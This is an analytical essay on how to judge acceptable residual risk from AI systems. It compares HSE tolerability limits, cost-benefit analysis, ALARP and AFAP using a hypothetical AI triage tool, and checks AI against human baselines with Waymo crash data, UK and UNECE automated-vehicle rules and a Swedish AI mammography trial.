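The simplest test sets a maximum risk for any one person. If the risk is above the limit and nobody can reduce it, the activity is unacceptable whatever its benefits. HSE describes this as an equity-based test, because it starts from the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. HSE uses these figures as guidelines:

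| Yearly risk of death to one person | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable, save in exceptional cases |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The limit for the public is stricter because other people impose the risk on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE first suggested the upper limits for nuclear power stations, and it admits they "rarely bite". Even in construction, the yearly risk of death was 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000, far below the limit for workers. HSE first published this framework in 1988 and still relies on it. HSE (2025) says it is reviewing the guidelines that inspectors use to apply ALARP but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

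HSE drew up its figures for industrial hazards, so applying them to a hospital is only an illustration. Each patient visits once a year, so the annual residual risk is 1 in 20,000, which is in the tolerable band. If the upper limit were the only test, the hospital would have no reason to reduce the risk further and would not need the doctor's check. It could even drop the nurse's check, since the AI alone causes ten deaths among 100,000 patients, which is exactly the limit of 1 in 10,000.

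It also leaves out the alternatives. Without the AI, staff mistakes cause fifteen deaths a year, or about 1 in 6,700, which is over the limit. Applying the limit rigidly would close the department, and many more patients would then die for lack of treatment. HSE allows for cases like this and accepts, for example, that emergency services may briefly run intolerable risks while saving lives.

Whether the risk is tolerable also depends on whose risk the hospital measures. The figure of 1 in 20,000 is an average over everyone who comes in, including people with sprained ankles. An urgent patient runs a risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. If the nurse's check works equally well at all ages, patients over 60 run a risk of 1 in 12,500 and younger patients 1 in 50,000, because more of the older patients are urgent cases. HSE asks employers to assess risk for a "hypothetical person", such as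 the person most exposed, and to use several such people where different groups are exposed. The hospital would have to decide whether its hypothetical person is somebody arriving at the door or somebody already having a heart attack.

A limit on individual risk also cannot deal with one event that kills many people. For a major industrial site, HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This criterion comes from a political judgement about one place, the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed a study of the installations, and ministers judged the risk that remained after improvements to be just tolerable.

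A risk can also be small enough to count as negligible and still be unacceptable. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of dying from the use of gas in Britain was 1 in 1,510,000. HSE took enforcement action anyway, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, many of them young, in greater danger.

### Cost-benefit analysis

In plain cost-benefit analysis, an organisation adds a safety measure if its benefits are worth more than it costs. If the measure costs *C*, prevents *n* deaths and has no other benefit, the test is whether

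*n × V > C*

where *V* is the *value of preventing a fatality*. The name is misleading. HSE stresses that *V* is neither what society would pay to save a particular person nor the compensation due for a death. It measures what a small reduction in risk is worth when many people share it. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average, so *V* is £2 million.

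With that assumed value, the doctor's check produces £5 million of benefit a year for £10 million. Cost-benefit analysis therefore rejects it.

The official value is somewhat higher. Regulators take it from the Department for Transport, which uses it to appraise road schemes. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives an average of £2,411,659 for each person killed on the roads, at 2023 prices despite the title. In its figures for fatal collisions, pain, grief and suffering make up about two-thirds of the casualty cost, and lost output makes up most of the rest. At the official value, the doctor's check is worth about £6 million a year, which is still well below its cost.

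The answer could change if the hospital counted years of life instead of deaths. In *Cost Benefit Analysis*, a written answer to Parliament, Lord Livermore (2025) gave the Treasury's value for a *quality-adjusted life year* (one year in full health, or a longer period in poor health) as £70,000 at 2020–21 prices. Ignoring inflation and discounting, a measure costing £4 million per death prevented is worth the money at that value only if each survivor gains at least 57 healthy years. Most of the patients who die are over 60, so the check would fail by a wide margin. Counting deaths treats patients aged 25 and 85 alike, while counting years favours the younger one, so an analyst has to choose between these moral positions before doing the arithmetic.

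Cost-benefit analysis has the advantage of showing what else the money could do. If the hospital could prevent eight deaths a year by spending the same £10 million on treating infections sooner, buying the doctor's check instead would mean more than five extra deaths a year. But the method sets no upper limit on risk. If an activity were profitable enough, its benefits could outweigh a 1 in 100 chance of killing a particular neighbour, though HSE regards some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits.

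HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* includes a commitment to make clear that a project is not automatically poor value for money because its measured benefits are smaller than its costs. The doctor's check has a benefit-cost ratio of 0.5 at the assumed value, but it could still be approved for reasons that the analysts left out.

### ALARP and gross disproportion

British workplace safety law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats this as the same test as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner had died when part of an underground road gave way. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether it had been reasonably practicable to make the road's roof and sides secure.

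Lord Justice Asquith described the test as a pair of scales, on which the mine owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may leave out the precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The burden of proof is therefore on the owner. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost counts for less as the risk increases.

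Regulators have since turned the scales into a ratio. As HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* puts it in outline, an employer may leave out a measure if

*C / B > D*

*C* is the cost, *B* is the benefit in money and *D* is the *disproportion factor*. When *D* is 1, this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A higher factor favours safety. No court has said what *D* should be, and HSE has no formula for it. According to HSE, its nuclear inspectors started from figures put to a public inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

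If each death prevented is valued at £2 million, the doctor's check costs twice what it is worth. With a factor of 3 for the hospital's patients, the hospital must add the check, because the ratio of cost to worth is below 3. At the official value for each death prevented, the ratio falls to about 1.7, and the hospital would have to add the check even with a factor of 2.

A factor of 3 is arguably too low here because patients are members of the public and their risk is already half the upper limit. HSE's guidance for major chemical sites, since withdrawn, mentioned a suggested maximum factor of 10 and allowed assessors to raise the factor where HSE expected children, elderly people or hospital patients to be exposed. But counting years of life instead of deaths would weaken the case for the check. With a factor of 3 and the Treasury's value of £70,000 for each healthy year, the hospital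 would have to add the check only if each patient it saved gained at least 19 healthy years.

Several rules limit what an employer can put on the scales:

- HSE disregards whether a particular employer can afford the measure, so a poor hospital must meet the same standard as a rich one.
- Savings from the measure reduce its cost. If the doctor's check also avoided £1 million of unnecessary scans, its net cost would be £9 million.
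- Harm from the same hazard reduces the benefit. If waiting for the doctor caused half a death a year on average, the check would prevent only two deaths, at £5 million each.
- Of the options whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, the employer must take the one that leaves the least risk. A cheaper check that prevented one death for £2 million would not be enough.

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) regulates safety on Britain's railways. Its *Assessing whether risks on Britain’s railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025), where SFAIRP means "so far as is reasonably practicable", tells companies to weigh the cost of a precaution for each piece of equipment against the danger from that piece. A company cannot reject the precaution because the total cost for all its similar equipment would be excessive. Under the same rule, an AI supplier to 200 such hospitals could not reject the doctor's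 check just because the total would be £2 billion.

Most employers never do these calculations. HSE expects them to follow *relevant good practice*, meaning precautions that it recognises as sufficient for a particular hazard. Somebody will have weighed the costs and risks when the practice was established. For example, a machine needs a guard even if people use it only briefly. An employer cannot use a cost-benefit calculation to justify doing less than good practice, and ORR does not accept such a calculation as the only argument. Common practice in an industry is not necessarily good practice. For a new technology such as AI triage, there may be no good practice to follow, and the hospital would then have to assess the risks and costs explicitly.

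The result can be hard to predict. A later ORR review found "a lack of consistency" in how reasonable practicability is tested in the rail industry, even though the industry has had decades of practice and a published value for each death prevented.

A factor above 1 makes most sense when the money would otherwise go to shareholders. It corrects for a company's temptation to underestimate dangers to other people and leaves a margin for errors in the estimates. It makes less sense when the money would otherwise pay for treatment, because a hospital that spends £10 million to prevent 2.5 deaths may be giving up a chance to prevent eight. When HSE considers whether a railway should invest in safety, it leaves the government to decide whether the health service could make better use of the money, but a hospital cannot set that question aside so easily.

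ALARP survived a challenge under European law. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to ensure the safety and health of their workers in every aspect of their work, and it lets countries limit employers' responsibility only for unforeseeable or exceptional events. The European Commission argued that the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" let British employers avoid responsibility in more cases than this. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (case C-127/05), the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the claim in June 2007. It held that the directive did not require employers to be liable without fault, and that the Commission had not proved that the British wording narrowed the duty itself. The judgment shows that an EU duty to "ensure" safety need not mean a guarantee against every accident. However, the court decided the case on what the Commission had failed to prove, and did not rule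 that the directive and ALARP require the same thing.

### AFAP and the dispute over medical devices

Read literally, AFAP requires every possible reduction in risk, whatever the price. The hospital would have to add the doctor's check whether it cost £10 million or £100 million a year. The phrase has long appeared in EU law on medical devices, where manufacturers and the European Commission disagreed over whether manufacturers could take cost into account.

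*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces the dispute over whether medical device makers may consider cost when reducing risk. Device makers manage risk according to an international standard, ISO 14971. The edition in force in 2010 treated "as far as possible" (AFAP) much like "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), letting manufacturers weigh costs, but with a strong bias towards safety. The European Commission objected that year, and the European edition of 2012 accordingly stated that manufacturers had to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

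The private bodies that certify devices then reported that they no longer knew "where to stop reducing risk before a product can be placed on the market". An engineer can nearly always add another test or alarm. Some consultants advised manufacturers to go on analysing costs but to keep the analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that forbidding people to mention costs can make their decisions less honest. In practice, certifiers came to accept *state-of-the-art* controls as evidence that a manufacturer had reduced risk as far as possible. The term usually means something close to current good practice, so a test that sounded absolute came to depend on what the industry normally does.

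The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, kept the phrase but qualified it. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". They may therefore stop when another control would reduce a device's usefulness more than it would improve safety. Literal AFAP would seem to require the hospital to send every patient to the front of the queue, but the qualification rules this out because urgent patients would then gain nothing from the sorting.

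The qualification about the benefit-risk ratio doesn't clearly let manufacturers consider cost. The ratio compares a device's benefits to patients with its risks to them, not with the manufacturer's expenses. If the doctor's check delayed nobody, its price alone would not worsen the ratio, and the hospital would apparently still have to add it. A manufacturer could reply that a device too expensive to sell benefits no one, which may be true, but this concerns how many patients get the device, not how safe it is for those who do. The first draft of the AI Act used "as far as possible" without the qualification, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing about that draft, urged lawmakers to allow explicitly for reasonableness and cost.

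The tests differ most clearly when the hospital can keep buying safety. Suppose each further £10 million a year pays for another check that halves whatever misses remain. At an assumed £2 million for each death prevented, and judging each check on its own, the hospital would have to add the following:

| Further check | Deaths prevented a year | Cost per death prevented | Cost-benefit analysis | ALARP, factor 3 | ALARP, factor 10 | AFAP, ignoring cost |
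|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 | £4m | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 1.25 | £8m | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 0.63 | £16m | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.31 | £32m | No | No | No | Yes |

A fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 would require none of these checks, since the hospital already meets it. Under a literal reading of AFAP, the hospital could never stop adding checks, because halving even a small number of misses still reduces risk.

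ALARP is less definite than the table suggests, because the result depends on the starting point used for comparison. HSE tells its inspectors to compare each option, or combination of options, with the present situation. The first two checks together cost £20 million and prevent 3.75 deaths, a benefit valued at £7.5 million. The ratio of cost to benefit is about 2.7, so with a factor of 3 the hospital would have to buy both checks, even though the second fails when judged on its own.

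There is still a case for AFAP. Suppliers know the real cost of a precaution better than any regulator does, and they gain by exaggerating it when a high cost excuses them from taking the precaution. AFAP removes that excuse, so suppliers have no reason to exaggerate and have a reason to look for cheaper ways to reduce risk. This argument is strongest for precautions that cost little compared with the harm, but ALARP would require those too. For very expensive precautions, AFAP needs some other limit, and if the law doesn't set one, certifiers and manufacturers will.

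### Who bears the risk

All of these calculations start from expected totals, which don't show who bears the risk. Suppose that 2,000 of the hospital's 100,000 patients speak little English and that two of the five deaths occur among them, because the AI misreads their descriptions of pain. Their risk is 1 in 1,000, but the totals would not reveal this, because the average is still 1 in 20,000 and the doctor's check still costs £4 million per death prevented.

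The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson criticises this kind of adding up in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). If only the total matters, a benefit to one person can cancel a danger to another who gains nothing. He starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Taken strictly, this right would forbid driving and almost every other activity, so Hansson allows it to give way when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, I may endanger you by driving because you may endanger me in the same way and we both benefit from being able to travel.

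On that view, the AI is easy to justify to most of the patients, because it reduces deaths among them from about 14.7 to three a year. It is hard to justify to the 2,000, who bear a new danger so that other people can be safer. If staff without the AI missed them no more often than anyone else, their risk was about 1 in 6,700 before, and the AI has made it more than six times as high.

Defenders of the standard tests can make the good reply that hospitals should stop using one total for everybody. An upper limit on individual risk already protects a small group if the hospital measures that group's risk separately. HSE also wants employers to check whether a precaution that is too expensive across a whole system is reasonably practicable where the risk is highest. Giving the doctor's check only to the 2,000 patients would cost £200,000 a year and prevent one death. That is a tenth of the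 £2 million assumed value of preventing a death, so even cost-benefit analysis requires the check. But the reply depends on the hospital knowing which patients the AI fails, and a hospital that records only the overall miss rate will not find out.

### Consent

Nobody asked the patients whether the hospital could expose them to the AI's mistakes, and some arrive unconscious and can't be asked. A surgeon normally needs a patient's consent even for an operation that is clearly in the patient's interest. So it may seem odd that a hospital can impose a risk on 100,000 people because an analyst has found that the benefit outweighs the risk on average.

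Requiring everyone's consent would be worse. One person's refusal could keep the system from everybody else, including the ten people a year whose lives the AI and the nurse's check together save. Hansson points out that, in general, giving every exposed person a veto would bring ordinary social life to a stop. HSE's example is electricity, which carries an annual risk of death of around one in a million but saves many more lives through light, heat and life-support machines.

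The tests partly make up for the lack of consent by giving some extra weight to risks that people did not choose. HSE's upper limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, and its inspectors have used the highest disproportion factors for high risks to the public. Neither measure gives patients a say, and a stricter number does not adequately replace an explanation of why they should bear the risk. Where individual choice is possible, a hospital could easily offer it, for example by letting a patient who is well enough ask a nurse to do the sorting.

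### When nobody knows the probabilities

All four tests would be easier to apply if the hospital knew its true miss rate. Suppose the figure of 2% comes from a trial with 500 urgent patients, ten of whom the system missed. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is then about 1% to 3.7%. At 1%, the doctor's check would prevent 1.2 deaths a year at a cost of £8.3 million each, and ALARP with a factor of 3 would no longer require it. At 3.7%, the check would prevent 4.6 deaths a year at £2.2 million each, and even plain cost-benefit analysis would require it if the hospital uses the official value of a death prevented.

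HSE and ORR ask for *sensitivity analysis*, in which the analyst changes the uncertain figures one at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. Here it does, so a larger trial is probably the sensible next step. A company that wants to leave out a precaution has to show that its costs are grossly disproportionate, and a calculation that reverses within the margin of error is weak evidence of that.

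Sampling error can be estimated, but nobody can put a range on how often the AI will miss a kind of stroke that no test patient had. Hansson uses the term *tuxedo fallacy* for treating all decisions as if they were bets at a roulette table, where the odds are known, when many are more like walking into a jungle. A precise figure for residual risk can encourage this mistake, because the figure leaves out unknown risk.

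HSE replies that regulators can act without probabilities. They construct credible scenarios, from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one, and choose precautions against them. If a chemical may cause cancer and nobody knows how often, they can assume that it does and control it strictly. They also give more weight to the severity of harm when it would be irreversible or affect future generations, and they do not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk. The hospital could likewise assume that the AI will miss every stroke of some unusual kind, and have a nurse examine any patient with a sudden change in speech or vision.

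Scenarios have their own weakness, because people can imagine a disaster for almost anything. HSE concedes that decisions based on worst cases may systematically overestimate risk and secure benefits at a disproportionate cost. The emergency department also has to consider the worst cases without the AI, since an exhausted nurse working without it may miss the unusual stroke too. A hospital that considers worst cases only for the AI could choose the option that kills more patients.

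## Comparison with human performance in driving and cancer screening

Human drivers cause crashes and radiologists miss cancers, so one way to judge an AI system is to compare it with them. Under this *comparative test*, a remaining risk is acceptable if the system is at least as safe as whatever it replaces. The test does not require putting a price on a death prevented or agreeing on a maximum risk. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the US Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), makes the moral argument for it in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, saying that people have expected driverless cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes tens of thousands of deaths.

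The result depends on the comparator. In the emergency department, the AI alone misses 4% of urgent cases. The hospital could set it against any of the following (all the figures are invented):

| Comparator | Urgent cases missed | Result for the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's present staff | 6% | Passes |
| A rested and experienced nurse | 3% | Fails |
| The best emergency department in the country | 2.5% | Fails |
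| A nurse working with the AI | 2% | Fails |

The most useful comparator is something the hospital could do instead. If it can't recruit experienced nurses, their 3% rate doesn't help its current patients, though a regulator might still set it as a target for suppliers. If the hospital can afford the nurse's check, a comparison with unaided staff is too lenient, because the AI alone would pass while causing five more deaths a year than an available alternative. Passing also doesn't settle whether further precautions are worth taking, which is the question under ALARP.

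### What regulators require of driverless cars

In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry (BMVI) published 20 guidelines in *Automated and Connected Driving*. According to the summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission considered automated driving an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers do, a condition it called a "positive balance of risk". The comparison is with human drivers overall, including drunk and exhausted ones. A car only slightly safer than human drivers overall would meet the condition, and society would then have a reason to promote the technology as well as permit it.

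Britain chose a stricter benchmark. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The government published draft principles in June 2026 in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), which closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

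The consultation explains that careful and competent drivers are safer than average because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard than careful and competent driving. The government replied that nobody had defined one, and that extra demands would delay vehicles that could already prevent injuries. It also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because too few driverless vehicles operate in Britain to produce statistically reliable results and collision figures are available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

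Officials would therefore look mainly at behaviour, such as whether a vehicle anticipates hazards, obeys traffic law and adapts to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. The British government assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. That assumption is less reliable for software than for people. A short driving test works for people partly because someone who copes with ordinary traffic can usually also recognise a fallen tree, whereas software that passes the same test may not recognise one.

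ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, uses another phrase, the absence of *unreasonable risk*. It covers dangers that arise without anything breaking, such as when a camera works as designed but the software mistakes a white lorry for open sky. In the car industry's standards, a risk is unreasonable if society's moral ideas make it unacceptable in the circumstances, but the phrase itself provides no test for deciding when that is the case.

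On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must run a safety management system and use a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that their driverless system poses no unreasonable risk. The draft of the rules quoted in the British consultation also requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver".

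British officials expected that regulation to come into force in early 2027. A parallel set of UN rules takes effect only through each country's own rule-making, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation's advocacy director welcomes both sets of rules but says they do not definitively validate the technology.

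### What the crash records show

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and publishes how far they drive, so researchers can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. Other operators publish little or no mileage, so nobody can make the same comparison for them. The two newest sets of results come from Waymo and from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates from the IIHS study.

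| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–76%) |

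Both sources count crashes regardless of who was at fault. The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes in each row (about 3, 183 and 64), with the human rates taken as exact. They leave out errors in the human baseline, which may well matter more than chance variation in the Waymo counts.

People do not report every crash, while Waymo must report even minor ones, which complicates the comparison. US estimates suggest that drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo scales up the human injury rate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Teoh and colleagues instead read the descriptions of crashes involving driverless and supervised vehicles, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They considered only 22% of 736 crashes even possibly reportable. Such judgements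 are subjective, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each case or all three discussed it.

The human crash rate used as a baseline also depends on which streets are counted. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, while the IIHS study found 35% fewer reportable crashes, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. The two figures cover different types of crashes and different periods. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense districts tend to have more crashes. The IIHS study used the average for the whole urban area. Its results elsewhere ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

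A comparison with newer cars makes less difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. It reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving the latest cars. These figures imply that the latest cars had about 20% fewer such claims than the average car. A system only 10% better than average would therefore have done worse than the latest cars, but Waymo did better than both groups.

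These figures don't directly test the British standard. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey describes the human drivers in the comparison as people "who can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". Under the draft British principles, comparison data should represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Waymo compares its software with such a driver when it studies how to avoid collisions, but says it can't calculate a crash rate for one because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Careful drivers would need about 82% fewer injury crashes than average to match Waymo's record, and they may or may not achieve that.

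The figures are also weak evidence about deaths alone. US roads have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause only three or four over the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo therefore does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes. It also says that lower crash rates do not establish that its cars are safe enough. Before each release, it uses a safety case to decide whether they are safe enough, and it later checks that decision against the crash record.

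### The Swedish mammography trial

Traffic researchers have to construct a human baseline from records that other people kept for other purposes. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) avoided most of that difficulty in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, a randomised trial published in *The Lancet*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to one of two kinds of breast screening, so the groups should have differed little in age, health or anything else that affects cancer.

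In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first estimated the risk from each image. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. The trial therefore compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and the AI never decided alone.

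The counts below come from an earlier report on the trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). A false alarm means that a woman was called back for further tests and turned out not to have cancer.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
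|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI found a larger share of the cancers than those without it, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). They raised almost the same number of false alarms and did 44% fewer readings.

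*Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening, either before the next one is due or within two years of the last. They were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

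The trial still met its main goal, which was to show that AI was not much worse. In such a *non-inferiority trial*, researchers decide beforehand how much worse a new method may be and still count as acceptable. Gommers and colleagues chose a margin of a 20% rise in the interval cancer rate, and the worst plausible result, an 18% rise, was just inside it. The choice of margin is a judgement about acceptable risk. At the comparison group's rate, a 20% rise would mean about 35 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women.

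Even with AI, screening did not find 82 of the 420 known cancers, nearly one in five. Better reading of the mammograms could have found only some of these. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs in 31% and nothing in the other 69%, even with hindsight. If the Swedish cancers were similar, about 25 of the 82 were visible on the mammogram. To find most of the rest, doctors would need another kind of scan or more frequent screening.

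In the table, radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the additional cancers would probably have appeared more than two years after screening, and finding them early may have helped those women. Others might never have caused symptoms, and treating those women would have harmed them without benefit. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial measured neither this *overdiagnosis* nor deaths from breast cancer. A higher detection rate is therefore good evidence that fewer cancers were missed, but weaker evidence that harm was reduced.

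A stronger comparator might also give a less favourable result. Another Swedish study kept both radiologists and added AI as an independent third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this detected cancer better than ordinary double reading. A hospital with plenty of radiologists might prefer that arrangement to one that cuts their readings by nearly half. Where radiologists are scarce, two readers plus AI may not be feasible, and the comparison in the other Swedish trial is then more useful.

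### Who suffers the remaining harm

A lower total can conceal a higher risk for some people, as with the emergency patients who speak little English. Waymo's figures are partial evidence against this concern in driving. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, 86% fewer that injure cyclists and 82% fewer that injure motorcyclists, so passengers do not appear to have been made safer by putting any of these groups at greater risk.

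The benefits are uneven. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, so they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers, while other drivers ran into Waymo cars only 40% less often. In most of the remaining rear-end collisions, another driver hits a Waymo car, so an assessment that counted only how often Waymo cars hit the vehicle ahead would miss them.

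Broad categories can also hide differences between smaller groups. The pedestrian figures do not show whether the cars detect wheelchair users as reliably as other pedestrians, or children as reliably as adults. In the Swedish trial, the gain in detection was similar across age groups and levels of breast density, but the researchers did not record ethnicity, so they could not check whether the AI worked equally well for all ethnic groups.

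The British government says that safer roads overall should not come at the expense of any group. Its draft principle for manufacturers is weaker, since it covers only a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group". That wording seems to allow a small increase in risk for, say, cyclists if the risk to other people falls enough. A stricter rule would require each group's risk to stay the same or fall, but regulators could enforce it only for groups large enough for their risk to be measured.

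A harder version of the objection is that some people injured by driverless cars would have been safe with human drivers, even if the cars lowered everyone's risk. A drunk driver who hits a tree has also contributed to his own injury, whereas a pedestrian hit by a driverless car may have done nothing wrong. The usual reply is that nobody could have identified the victims in advance, and each person had good reason to prefer the lower risk. That is a sound reason to permit the cars, but it doesn't settle what operators owe the people their cars injure.

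### New and shared mistakes

Driverless cars avoid many human errors but make some that few people would make. Teoh and colleagues describe a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo. The Cruise car then dragged her. Such crashes may be too rare to change the average much, but they can still matter to regulators because an unfamiliar mistake may reveal a fault that will cause more harm in other circumstances.

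One tired driver misjudging an icy bend doesn't make drivers elsewhere more likely to do so, but a whole fleet may run the same faulty software. Waymo notes that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall. Hundreds of millions of safe miles there provide little evidence about the first icy morning in a colder city, when every car might make the same mistake within an hour. The average crash rate also combines many versions of the software, so it can't show that the newest version is safe.

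Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers can correct a known fault in every car, whereas millions of human drivers would each have to learn the lesson. A regulator can also stop a fleet while engineers investigate. These measures help with faults that appear gradually, but they help less with one that injures many people on its first day. A company therefore needs to test for shared faults before release, even if its past record is good.

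Human supervision gives less protection if people copy the AI's mistakes. Sánchez reviews experiments in which readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI gave wrong advice or missed a cancer. If nurses in the emergency department came to trust the AI and caught a quarter of its mistakes rather than half, the miss rate would rise from 2% to 3%, and deaths would rise from 5 to 7.5 a year.

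A person working with AI may also do worse than the AI alone. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors using the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Researchers therefore have to test the combination directly, because they can't infer its performance from that of the doctor or the AI. The trial used written cases and an older model, so it does not show that hospitals should remove the doctors.

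### When the comparison goes out of date

A regulator that compares every new system with the drivers of 2024 will gradually become too lenient. The British government wants to cut road deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022–2024. If it succeeds and traffic stays the same, a car that only matches the 2022–2024 average will be nearly three times as dangerous as the average vehicle in 2035. The Act's second aim helps because it requires roads to be safer than they would otherwise be, a comparison that changes as human drivers and ordinary cars improve.

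If regulators compare each new system only with the last one and always allow it to cause up to 20% more harm, the third system could cause 73% more harm than the original method. To prevent this, they can also require every new system to do at least as well as an earlier, well-tested comparator.

The human baseline can also get worse. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors found a type of precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. This was a single before-and-after study, so something else may have caused the fall. But if doctors do lose skill this way, a later comparison would make the AI look better partly because its use had made the doctors worse.

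A newer version of an AI system can improve on some measures and not others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography system. The newer one gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure was about 45% in both versions. The interval cancer result gives a hospital no reason to expect an upgrade to catch more of the cancers that radiologists miss, although the hospital would expect this if it looked only at the first result.

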